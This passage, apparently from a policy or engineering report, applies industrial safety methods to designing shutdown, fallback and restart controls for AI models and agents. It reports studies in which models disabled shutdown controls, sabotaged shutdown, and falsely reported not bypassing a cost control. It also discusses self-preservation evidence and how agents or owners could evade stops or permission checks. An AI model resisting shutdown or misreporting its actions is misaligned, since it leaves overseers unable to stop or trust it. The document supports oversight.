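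Engineers have often assumed too low a beta factor. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance reports from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. It suggested beta factors of 12% for shutdown valves and 20% for fire dampers, while the industry's data handbook gave 5% for both. The results varied widely between installations. The study did not cover logic solvers, the part of a plant's shutdown system most like software, and there seems to be no published figure for AI shutdowns, so the 10% used here is only an assumption.

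One of their cases shows how easily a shared fault can escape notice. During a fire, several shutdown valves on one installation closed too slowly. The valves may have been in perfect order, but they all drew power from the same hydraulic unit, and a recent overhaul had probably left air in its lines.

### What a developer and a product maker may share

Hauge and colleagues distinguish a root cause, such as a botched overhaul, from a coupling factor, which is a feature shared by several components that lets the root cause affect them all. The developer's switch and the product maker's switch may look independent because they belong to different companies, but they can have many coupling factors.

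| What both switches may rely on | How one failure could disable both | A more independent arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cloud control plane, the software through which customers change servers and access rules | Nobody can change the rules, while servers already running continue to answer requests | A stop inside the product's own program, which needs no change to the cloud account |
| Login service | Staff at both companies cannot sign in | An emergency account that uses a different login service |
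| Network | Neither company's command reaches its target | A permission that expires unless the program renews it |
| Staff | One contractor maintains both switches and makes the same mistake twice | Different people, who test on different days |
| Monitoring software | A faulty screen shows both companies that all is well | A second measurement, such as the supplier's own record of orders |
| Operations code that an AI model writes or runs | The same coding error appears in both switches, or the AI that carries out the shutdown depends on the model being withdrawn | Short, conventional code that people have read and that calls no model |

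In the last case, the shutdown could stop itself partway through. If an AI agent works through a list of shutdown steps, and the first step withdraws the model the agent runs on, nobody will carry out the rest.

An ordinary mistake can lock operators out of their own systems. On 4 October 2021, a command issued during routine maintenance accidentally disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another. Facebook had a tool to block dangerous commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one, and the company's services disappeared from the internet for about six hours. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) imagines a rogue AI locking out its controllers by changing the passwords on its own servers, and treats such scenarios as science fiction.

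According to Facebook's account, the failure also broke many of the internal tools that its engineers normally used to investigate and repair such problems. The main network and the separate network for emergency access were both down. The company sent engineers to the data centres, where security measures slowed them down. Facebook had practised for large failures, but never for the loss of the whole network between its data centres.

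That failure took Facebook's services offline, so nothing dangerous kept running. But if an AI developer lost its internal tools in the same way, copies of its model on Amazon Bedrock could keep answering requests, and the staff who needed to ask AWS to withdraw them might have no email or contact list. A printed phone number for AWS would be a useful safeguard.

A shared dependency is dangerous only if its failure leaves the hazard in place. If the login service fails, nobody can sign in to stop the agent, but the agent still stops when its permission expires. That may be a minute later or as much as twelve hours later, depending on how long the permission lasts. Shortening the permission may therefore be cheaper than building a second login service, although it makes needless stoppages more likely.

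Where a dependency does matter, HSE recommends different technology, independent utilities, separate maintenance and test procedures, and physical separation. Different technology matters because a second copy of the same software contains the same bugs, as it did in Ariane 5's two guidance computers. A drill can reveal dependencies nobody has listed. For example, the product maker could disable its staff's usual logins for an hour and see whether anyone can still stop the agent.

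### Independence from the model

One way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, either in a message or in the standing instructions that accompany each request. This works only if the model complies. The model might misread the message, or the surrounding program might not deliver it until the current step ends.

Some models have also sabotaged their own shutdown in contrived tests. But in more realistic computer tasks, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that ten models took shortcuts, such as disabling shutdown controls or spending another team's budget, in only 5.1% of runs.

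The same experiments suggest how well an instruction works as a safeguard. Shortcuts were most common when the researchers had blocked the permitted way to finish the task. In a small follow-up under that condition, on the three tasks that had produced the most shortcuts, two Gemini models took one in 13 of 18 runs without a reminder of the policy and in four with it. The reminder probably helped, but even the lowest safety integrity level, SIL 1, requires a shutdown function to work at least nine times in ten.

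We may never be able to measure resistance to shutdown well enough to rely on a model's cooperation. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence rather than how likely the behaviour is. They also argue that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous behaviours both realistically and responsibly. A shutdown that does not need the model's cooperation avoids this problem.

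As Perez points out, the program that acts on a model's output is conventional software. An operator can therefore stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

This works only if the agent cannot alter those controls. The purchasing agent needs permission to read stock levels and place orders, but not to edit access rules, create new keys or change the size check. With those extra permissions, it could undo a stop, even by mistake. An agent that manages cloud servers is harder to restrict, because changing access rules may be part of its job. Its operator would need to keep the shutdown controls in a separate account that the agent cannot access.

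Some companies already sell controls of this kind. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product called Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent needs. Its maker says the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it. That can only be true for credentials the product can block, so an agent that had found an employee's password in an old email might still be able to use it.

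Operators should not rely on the agent to confirm that a stop has worked, either. In one run that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe, a model changed a shutdown control meant to limit costs, then reported that it had avoided bypassing such controls. The rules of that run allowed the change, and the researchers do not conclude that the false report was deliberate. But an operator who trusted the report would have been wrong about whether the control still worked. After stopping the purchasing agent, the hospital should check the supplier's record of orders instead of asking the agent.

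### When the shutdown system is the target

The beta factor describes accidental faults. An attacker can disable both switches on purpose and choose when to do it, so a low beta factor gives little reassurance about sabotage.

The Triton malware targeted the shutdown system at the Saudi petrochemical plant. According to FireEye, the security firm that investigated, the attackers gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program the plant's safety controllers. They installed malware disguised as a program for reading the controllers' logs and used it to try to load their own code. The controllers had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes.

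The shutdown that exposed the malware happened when a comparison of the code on the controllers' duplicate processors failed. FireEye believed that the attackers had triggered the shutdown by accident while developing a way to cause physical damage. It also pointed out that someone who controls a safety system can shut down a healthy plant or prevent the shutdown of a dangerous one.

An AI shutdown faces both risks. Someone who took over the product maker's administrator account could stop every hospital's purchasing agent, or remove the size check and leave the agents running. The 61508 Association warns that cyber security risks grow as plants integrate their control and safety systems, and identifies a shared engineering workstation as a particular difficulty. A software company's closest equivalent is an account that can change both the product and its shutdown. A separate account for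 the shutdown would make an attack harder, especially if staff could not open it from the computers they use every day.

The key switch was a sensible protection because no remote attacker could turn it. But like the padlock at Buncefield, it worked only if someone put it back. A product maker could require a physical security key for each change to the size check and make the permission expire afterwards.

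### Do mandatory kill switches weaken security?

A law that requires a shutdown system could create a new weakness for attackers to target. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* makes this case against the American bill, describing a kill switch as a backdoor, a deliberate vulnerability that defenders will then struggle to protect.

The Clipper chip was an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993, with built-in access for the government. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data that gave the government access, and so encrypt their messages while keeping the government out. The article wrongly says that the flaw found that year let unauthorised parties exploit the government's access. Clipper is therefore better evidence that people can evade a mandatory control than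 that outsiders can hijack one. Evasion is also a risk for a kill switch, since a product could appear to comply while keeping another route to the model.

The article acknowledges another limit to the comparison, which is that Clipper threatened the confidentiality of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. A thief who stole a switch that only stops the purchasing agent could not use it to read the hospital's records. But an outage could still do serious harm if a bank, power grid or water system depended on the model.

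In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) defends his bill by pointing out that manufacturing plants, subways and power grids already have kill switches. This does not answer the security objection, because Triton targeted a plant's shutdown system. A better reply is that developers can already cut off the models they host. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 without a kill-switch law, and an intruder with the right administrator accounts could presumably have done the same. The U.S. House text also leaves the switch with the company and lets the government order its use, whereas Clipper gave the government built-in access.

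For hosted models, the bill would mostly formalise a power that already exists. It might even improve security if it required companies to protect that power properly, but it contains no security requirements for the switch. The CyberScoop article also raises the question of why foreign governments would run American agents that a developer can turn off remotely. The June withdrawal had already given them reason to worry.

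The objection is stronger where a rule would add remote control to equipment that has none. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Axios reports that the think tank said existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The chipmaker NVIDIA, which has a commercial interest, calls kill switches in chips "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". If many data centres relied on one authorisation service, an attacker who disabled it might stop them all.

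Adding a second switch creates a similar problem on a smaller scale. If either switch can stop the product, an attacker needs to capture only one to cause an outage, and accidental stoppages become roughly twice as common. Process plants often deal with this by installing three channels and acting when any two agree. With three switches arranged this way, an attacker who captures one cannot stop the product, and if one breaks, the other two can still stop it. With the fault rate, monthly tests and 10% beta factor used above, the PFD would be about 0.00022, almost the same as the 0.00021 for two switches. This arrangement requires a third switch, and stopping the product takes longer because a second switch must also respond.

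Even this arrangement would not prevent every false stop, since an attacker might capture two switches or the people in charge might make a mistake. The harm from a false stop depends largely on whether the hospital can still order saline without the agent.

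## What should the product do when its model stops?

Cutting off a model removes one hazard but may create another. A hospital that loses its AI purchasing agent, for example, still needs 400 bags of saline. Someone therefore has to design what the product does in the minutes and days after the shutdown.

### Cutting the power or stopping under control

Stopping a chemical plant abruptly can be dangerous. Perez explains that the running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and a sudden halt may release them all at once. An escalator that stops suddenly can also injure riders. For ordinary stops, Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop", which brought the steps gently to rest within 60 inches.

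IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes two ways of stopping. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors immediately. A category 1 stop removes it only after the control system has brought the machine to rest. The choice depends on the machine's risk assessment, according to Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1*. According to a robot manual's *Glossaries*, in a category 0 stop each joint brakes as hard as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path, while in a category 1 stop the arm stays on its path and the power goes off after one second or once the arm stands still. ABB's *Product manual* for its IRC5 robot controller makes category 1 the default, with a limit of about one second.

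That time limit matters because the slowdown can fail. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* says the controlled part of the stop is "not safety-relevant", so nobody should count on it. If the power goes off after a second regardless, a failed slowdown delays the power cut by only that second.

A software product can work the same way. The purchasing agent's program might get two minutes to close its tasks, after which its credentials expire whether or not it has finished. Ordinary code, not the model, should close the tasks. If an agent is emailing patient records to strangers, it is better to cut it off immediately, because every extra second may leak another record and an unfinished email does little harm.

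### Safe states for three kinds of product

A chat assistant only produces text, so its safe state is simple. It gives no new replies, tells users it is unavailable and keeps their conversations. That is not enough for someone who relies on it in a crisis. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper on how AI developers should respond to incidents, counts the makers of mental health apps among the safety-critical customers a developer should contact first. The notice in such an app would need to offer a person to call.

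For the purchasing agent, the specification already sets the safe state: the queue waits for human approval, and staff telephone urgent orders.

The choice is harder when the product controls equipment. If a model adjusts the pumps at a waterworks, stopping the pumps could leave a town without water, and leaving them at their last setting is safe only until a tank overflows or runs dry. In the safe state, a conventional controller runs the pumps within fixed limits while an operator watches. The waterworks must be able to stay in that state for as long as the model is off.

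Perez imagines a worse case, in which a misaligned agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. After the agent is halted, the plants would still take days to return to capacity. He proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities be legally required to maintain a minimum service during an AI interruption, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. The American continuity rules he cites cover emergency operations and recovery, but none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI. He would also require AI-run equipment to have a manual control that anyone present could use without a password. His example is an oven that overheats when a child is home alone.

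### Closing down the purchasing agent

Suppose the product maker has to stop the agent at 5:50, with 30 orders in the queue. A controlled stop could go in this order, with no step that uses the model:

1. **Queued tasks.** The program freezes the queue and accepts no new work. This comes first because it keeps all 30 orders, including the one for 4,800 bags, inside the hospital.
2. **Live credentials.** The product maker and the hospital revoke the agent's access to suppliers, email and the stock system. Staff need separate accounts of their own, or this step would lock them out just when they have orders to cancel.
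3. **Records.** The program copies the queue and the log of the agent's actions to storage that the agent cannot change. Nobody should delete or restart a server before this is done.
4. **Open orders.** Staff compare the log with each supplier's records. Some orders will be in doubt, because the agent sent them but received no confirmation. Repeating such an order may bring two deliveries, and ignoring it may bring none. A unique number on every order solves this if the supplier's system rejects repeats.
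5. **Handover.** A named buyer receives a list of what the hospital still needs, sorted by when each item will run out, with the suppliers' telephone numbers.

The product has to freeze the queue within the specification's two-minute response time. Reconciling the open orders can take hours, but staff need to call the supplier immediately about any wrong order already on its way. Perez found that neither SB 1047 nor the AI Kill Switch Act sets a sequence for its shutdown measures. The sequence matters here because a product maker that deleted the agent's server first could lose the log that staff need to find the orders already sent.

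The safe state also has a time limit. If the agent normally places 100 orders a day and each takes staff six minutes by telephone, replacing it would take ten hours of staff time a day. A hospital could postpone routine orders for a few days, but probably not for a month. The specification should define how long the hospital can remain in its safe state and what happens after that.

A shutdown leaves less to clean up if fewer actions become final immediately. Perez suggests holding some transfers before settlement, keeping deletions recoverable and delaying certain messages, except where delay would be dangerous. The ten-minute wait before each purchase order is a small example.

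### When a fallback undoes the shutdown

A fallback is whatever the product switches to when its model is unavailable. After the June withdrawal, Forrester's *Total Recall* advised companies to build software that can reroute work between providers, test fallback models in advance and list every workflow tied to a single model. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026) warned against relying on Anthropic's automatic switch to other Claude models. It recommended choosing an alternative based on each task's risk and pausing work that could not tolerate different safety behaviour. It added that some processes might have to "fail back" to humans.

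This is sound advice for an outage, but in a safety shutdown the router may pick another copy of the withdrawn model, or an earlier version with the same flaw. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues described full withdrawal as including the removal of previous versions when it is unclear whether going back to them would solve the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act lists a move to "an earlier version" among its possible measures, but that clause does not address whether the earlier version has the same flaw.

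Another company's model may not be safe either. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, attackers develop a technique that defeats one developer's filters, and the industry has to discuss whether to withdraw other models too. During the June dispute, Anthropic argued that other public models had comparable capabilities. If so, a customer who switched providers might have kept the capability that worried the government.

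A simple rule would prevent this. After a safety withdrawal, a product may switch only to a model or process that the withdrawal does not cover and that someone has cleared for the same hazard. If it has no such fallback, it must enter its safe state.

For the rule to work, the withdrawal notice must identify the model by its weights rather than by one online address. It should cover every host, and also related versions and fine-tuned copies until someone shows that they lack the flaw. The developer must also send a distinct signal for a safety withdrawal, because a router that receives only "model unavailable" will treat it as an outage, like a crashed server. If no reason arrives, the purchasing agent could hold its orders for 15 minutes while staff find out why the model stopped, since few hospital orders are that urgent. A system that handles emergency calls could not wait, so it would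 need a fallback, such as a human operator, that people had already approved for both safety withdrawals and outages.

### Three accidental tests of losing Fable 5

The June withdrawal was an easy test for fallbacks because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Gartner and Forrester both thought the immediate effect on businesses was limited for that reason. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that offers several companies' models, had a more realistic test when faults at a model provider disrupted Fable 5 on 16 July, 29 July and 1 August. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) describes the first incident, and two reports titled *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) describe the other two.

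| Date | Duration | Share of Fable 5 requests that failed | Delay before GitHub's first public notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | 4 h 31 min | 1.4% on average, 30.85% at worst | 3 h 32 min |
| 29 July | 2 h 6 min | 21% at worst | 22 min |
| 1 August | At least 20 min | Not published | Not known |

Copilot as a whole kept working well, with failures averaging only 0.006% of all requests on 29 July. During the incidents, GitHub advised users to pick another model or select "Auto", which lets Copilot choose. This works for a programmer who sees an error and can change a setting. An unattended purchasing agent has nobody watching to switch models, and on 16 July its operator would have waited three and a half hours for a public notice.

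The incidents were also only partial outages. Even at the worst moment, about seven in ten requests succeeded, so a product could often recover by retrying. If failures were independent, three attempts in a row would all have failed only about 3% of the time. After a withdrawal, every attempt fails, and a product that relied on retries in July might have no other fallback.

After the second incident, GitHub said it was adding "endpoint redundancy", presumably another route to the same model. This should make Copilot more reliable, but anyone withdrawing the model for safety reasons would have to close both routes.

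### Measures short of withdrawal

A developer can often reduce a danger without stopping every product. O'Brien and colleagues described a range of measures for doing this in 2023, drawing on an earlier list by Shevlane and colleagues. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restates them as a spectrum of measures that developers can combine. The AI Kill Switch Act includes several of them, including throttling and suspension. The table applies five of these measures to the purchasing agent.

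| Measure | What changes | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Throttling | Each hospital's agent can place at most ten orders a day | Each order is as likely to be wrong as before |
| Removing a capability | The agent can draft orders but not send them | A busy buyer may approve a bad draft |
| Restricting users | Only hospitals with a working approval step keep the agent | An approved hospital may still have the fault |
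| Suspension | No hospital can use the agent until a review is complete | Orders already sent continue, and so do other products that use the model |
| Withdrawal | The model stops in every product the developer can reach | Harmless products stop too |

Throttling suits harms that build up through volume, such as spam, but does little about a single harmful action like an order for 4,800 bags. Restricting only some users can keep essential services running. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the developer limits everyone's requests except those of approved customers such as emergency services. In another, the developer rejects this exemption because attackers could break into the approved accounts.

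A mild measure can also waste time if it fails. In a third scenario, the developer's system automatically cuts off most users when more than 3% of replies are unsatisfactory, but the approved users still get bad replies. Staff then shut the model down completely. A product maker that starts with throttling should decide in advance what result it expects and by when, and move to a stronger measure if throttling doesn't achieve it.

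Commercial pressure pushes companies towards the milder steps. *Deployment Corrections* raises the concern that they will be less willing to withdraw a model that is part of many products. It notes that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on either.

### The cost of stopping for nothing

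Fear of needless shutdowns (spurious trips) can make people weaken a safeguard before anyone has used it. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising the stop buttons on its escalators, fearing that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them.

A stop control doesn't help if people don't think to use it. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man trapped on an escalator for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped it. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the stop buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two incidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but they show that the delay can vary widely even when the machine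 and its button are the same.

People also lose patience with false alarms. The purchasing agent's specification allows one false stop a month and gives the expected rate of real oversized orders as one every two years. At those rates, staff would see 24 false stops for each real one. An employee who assumed every stop was false would be right 96% of the time, and would soon be tempted to switch the size check off.

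A bypass counts towards the probability of failure on demand (PFD), because a check that is switched off cannot work. The limit of 0.04 corresponds to 4% of the year, so if staff disabled the check for about 15 days a year, they would use up the whole allowance even if the software never developed a fault.

Making each false stop less disruptive is usually better than telling staff to be patient. If the check holds only the suspicious order, a buyer can clear a false alarm in a minute. The whole queue needs to stop only when the agent itself is suspect. The product maker should also record why each false stop happened and correct the common causes, such as an out-of-date figure for the hospital's usual order.

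Contracts can create the same temptation at a larger scale. A developer that has guaranteed a minimum uptime may owe refunds while its model is off. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exempting emergencies from these guarantees, so that developers don't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model.

### What must be true before a restart?

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how thorough a return to service can be. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air set off an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down.

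After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure and told Boeing to address the software. The aircraft kept flying. The second crash came four months after the first, and the FAA grounded the fleet three days later. FAA (2020), the agency's final review, required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a special procedure after any foreseeable failure of the system. A warning to hospital staff to "check quantities carefully" would have the same weakness as the FAA's first response, because it would rely on staff to make up for the failure.

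The 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the tests and reviews, and FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists the work required on each aircraft. Most of these steps have a counterpart for the purchasing agent.

| Condition | Boeing 737 MAX | Purchasing agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People understand the cause | The FAA identified seven safety issues | The product maker finds out why the agent ordered cases instead of bags |
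| The fix does not need a quick human reaction | The software compares two sensors and limits its own commands | The queue holds an oversized order even if nobody is watching |
| The fix works when other things fail | Engineers tested failure conditions, audited the software and flew the aircraft | Testers feed the agent wrong stock figures and disconnect a supplier |
| Outsiders have checked it | Experts with no part in the original approval reviewed the changes | Reviewers who did not build the agent examine the fix |
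| Each unit is ready | Every aircraft needed a sensor test and a flight before returning to service | Every hospital passes a test order through its own systems |
| People are ready | Pilots completed new training | Staff practise holding the queue and ordering by telephone |

Besides the faulty sensor reading, the FAA's review found another, extremely unlikely failure that would have required pilots to react quickly, and Boeing had to fix that too. When the FAA lifted the order, the Federal Register's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) still made flights conditional on the corrective work and training. EASA's *B737 MAX return to service report* called the changes required in Europe a package "complete only in its entirety", and European regulators continued to work on the aircraft afterwards.

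The evidence required to bring a model back should grow with the harm it could cause. A purchasing agent does not need the more than 60,000 hours of government review that the 737 MAX received. Fable 5 came back in under three weeks, but nobody had shown that the reported technique had hurt anyone. For a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar", with outside testing where possible and permanent retirement if no fix is good enough.

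It is also harder to show that a model's fix works. Boeing could change how the software used its sensors, whereas Anthropic's new classifier makes the reported technique much less likely to work, but not impossible. If 1% of attempts succeeded and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Repeated attempts are seldom independent, and the true rate may be lower, but whoever decides on a restart should consider how often an attacker can try. Because existing laws contain so little about restarts, Perez proposes that every emergency stop order specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met.

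Restarting the purchasing agent is risky because the queue still holds the orders from the evening it stopped, and staff have since bought the urgent items by telephone. Staff should cancel the queued orders before anyone releases the queue, issue the agent new credentials, and approve every order themselves for the first week. The product maker can begin with one hospital and add the others in groups. If it lifts the hold at all 200 hospitals without these precautions, the supplier will receive the order for 4,800 bags of saline that the hold had blocked.

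## What if the developer cannot reach the copy?

Some copies of a model run on machines where the developer has no account and perhaps no connection. The developer may still have some control if it prepared the copy before handing it over. How much control it has depends on whether it licensed the weights to a customer, installed them on a device that is often offline, or released them for anyone to download.

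### Licensed weights and expiring permission

Suppose a hospital runs the purchasing agent's model on its own server, under a licence from the developer. An order to stop may never reach that copy. An expiring permission lets the copy run only while it holds a recent authorisation, so it stops if no new one arrives, just as a loss of signal triggers a stop in many chemical plants.

The method relies on digital signatures. The developer signs each permission with a secret key, and the program that runs the model can check the signature but cannot forge one.

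1. The program sends the developer the server's identity, the version of the weights and a new random number.
2. The developer's permission service checks that the licence is valid and that no withdrawal covers this version.
3. The service returns a signed permission that contains the same details and an expiry time.
4. The program checks the signature and the random number, which stops anyone from reusing an old permission, and then runs the model.
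5. The program requests a new permission well before the old one expires. If none arrives in time, it puts the product into its safe state.

The service can also send a signed order to stop, so a connected copy might stop within minutes even if its permission lasts a day. The permission's lifetime matters when a fault or a person blocks the order.

A short permission lifetime limits that delay but makes needless stoppages more likely. Suppose the hospital loses contact with the permission service ten times a year for half an hour, twice a year for six hours, and once every five years for three days. It can still reach its suppliers during these outages, and its agent places 100 orders a day, spread evenly. The table covers the case where the program has just renewed its permission when contact fails.

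| Lifetime of the permission | Orders the agent could place before it stops | Needless stoppages a year | Hours without the model a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 1 | 12.2 | 28 |
| 1 hour | 4 | 2.2 | 24 |
| 1 day | 100 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 1 week | 700 | 0 | 0 |

A 15-minute permission prevents only about three more orders than a one-hour permission but causes ten more stoppages a year. A day seems reasonable for the purchasing agent, because the hospital can hold the queue itself if it sees a problem. A model that could help someone break into computer systems might justify a one-hour permission.

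The permission service can also fail for everyone at once. If permissions lasted one hour, a two-hour outage would stop the model at every hospital that used it. With one-day permissions, the model would keep running at nearly all of them, provided their programs renewed early.

### How the web moved from revocation to expiry

Website security involves the same choice between withdrawing a permission and letting it expire. A secure website has a certificate, a signed file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right site. If a thief steals the site's secret key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but this protects visitors only if news of the revocation reaches their browsers. Browsers often loaded a site even when the revocation check got no answer, because refusing would have blocked harmless sites whenever the checking service failed. An attacker who could block the check could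 therefore keep using a revoked certificate. Techlomedia's *Let's Encrypt Makes 6-Day and IP-Based TLS Certificates Generally Available* reports that many browsers and other programs ignore revocation altogether because of speed or configuration.

The industry has responded by making certificates expire sooner. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, has offered 90-day certificates since 2015 and now also offers six-day ones. Industry rules will limit all such certificates to 47 days from 15 March 2029, according to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. The six-day certificates expire so soon that they need no revocation information, according to Let's Encrypt's *Upcoming Features*.

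Let's Encrypt originally chose a 90-day certificate lifetime partly so that people could still renew by hand. It now accepts shorter lifetimes because automatic renewal has become common. A model's permission would need automatic renewal from the start, and a more dependable issuer. In May 2026, Let's Encrypt briefly had trouble issuing certificates, which the advisory firm Encryption Consulting treated as a warning to automate. A short interruption does little harm when certificates last 45 days, but it could stop every copy of a model whose permission lasts an hour.

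The comparison has a serious weakness, because the customer owns the machine that checks a licensed model's permission. A dishonest website cannot change the visitor's browser, which checks the site's certificate, but the customer's engineers could alter the program to skip the check or load the weights into another program that has none. Expiring permission in ordinary software can therefore stop a model when the connection is lost or the customer forgets to shut it down, but it does little against a customer determined to keep the model.

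### Moving the check into hardware

A developer can make the check harder to remove by encrypting the weights it delivers. It sends the key only to a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, which the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how keys built into the chip encrypt data as it leaves the processor, so that an intruder on the server cannot read the weights.

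Before releasing the key, the developer asks for an attestation, a signed report from the hardware that identifies the code in the protected area. If someone has removed the permission check, the report will not match the approved program, and the developer can withhold the key. When the permission expires, the approved program erases the key, and the hospital can no longer use the file.

Much of this technology already exists. MLCapsule, a research system published in 2021, ran a model in a protected area on the user's device while the model's provider controlled access, according to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026). *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a server that computes a digital fingerprint of the weights it has loaded and includes it in the attestation. The design uses AI chips with protected areas, such as Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin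 generations. A developer could use the fingerprint to confirm which version a hospital was running.

A broader control is a chip that needs a licence to run, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). The chip's manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version that a software update might add to existing chips. Each licence names one chip and allows a fixed number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip counts down the cycles and halts at zero unless it has another valid licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second. The chip needs no internet connection, because its owner can request licences by email and load them by hand.

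Intel already sells Intel On Demand, which uses licences to unlock processor features. But in April 2026 Ansari, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated off-switches built into AI chips as still needing research and development, a category for ideas without working prototypes. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate security, and Ansari cites an estimate of four more years for the chips to spread widely enough. If work began now, the chips would be widespread enough some time between 2032 and 2034.

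A chip licence is also poorly suited to stopping a single model, because Petrie's design turns the whole chip on or off. Withdrawing the licence to stop the purchasing agent could also stop a program on the same chip that reads X-rays. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes thousands of small locks spread across each chip, acknowledges that flaws in the locks could block legitimate use. Encrypted weights with an expiring key are better suited to stopping one faulty model.

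Congress is considering a more modest control, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to check whether they have been diverted to a forbidden destination, according to the March 2026 text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Negotiators may include it in the annual defence bill, whose final text Rehman expected in December. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them (*Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, Newsroom America, 2026). Knowing where a chip is could help investigators find a copy of a model, but it would not stop the copy from running.

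None of these controls is secure against every owner. CNAS called for hardening because manufacturers do not usually design commercial versions to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protected areas in Intel's processors. A chip's owner might also hoard licences, interfere with the counter or exploit an old software fault, and anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue licences at will. Petrie argues that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat across thousands of chips. That difficulty protects weights less than it protects chips, because one successful theft is enough to produce an unprotected copy that others can run elsewhere.

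Ansari therefore recommends hardware that reveals tampering, backed by inspections, rather than hardware that nobody can break. This would probably be enough for a hospital, which has little reason to attack its own server and could lose its contract if it did. It would not stop a government that wanted to keep the model and refused to admit inspectors.

### Devices that are often offline

A phone or tablet may be out of contact for days in normal use, so its permission has to last longer. Suppose a company provides home-care nurses with 10,000 tablets, each with a model that drafts supply orders. Of these, 9,000 connect every day, 900 once a week and 100 once a month.

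If the company withdraws the model by sending each tablet a shutdown order when it connects, up to 1,000 copies will still be running after a day and up to 100 after a week. A permission that expires after eight days would stop the last 100 sooner. But those tablets would also lose the model for about 22 days out of every 30 when nothing was wrong. The company could give nurses in remote areas a longer permission, or let an expired copy draft orders that a person must approve.

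Another option is to limit use instead of time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that allow a set amount of computing work, after which the chip stops or slows down. On a tablet, this would avoid relying on a clock that the user can turn back. A nurse who used the model for an hour a week would rarely reach the limit, but a tablet left in a drawer could still run a withdrawn model a year later. Limiting both time and use would prevent that.

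The permission should also be hard to move between devices. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes using the security hardware in phones and computers to tie licensed weights to a single device, and describes the idea as new. Most devices already have such hardware, but few developers seem to use it this way.

### When the developer can only send a notice

Without an expiring permission or a working update channel, the developer has to ask each customer to stop using the model. Vehicle recalls give some idea of how many would comply. American manufacturers must write to the owners of a recalled vehicle and offer a free repair. The US road safety regulator NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) found that in the fifth quarter after the remedy became available, more than a year on, owners had obtained it for 61% of the vehicles that major manufacturers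 recalled between 2010 and 2022.

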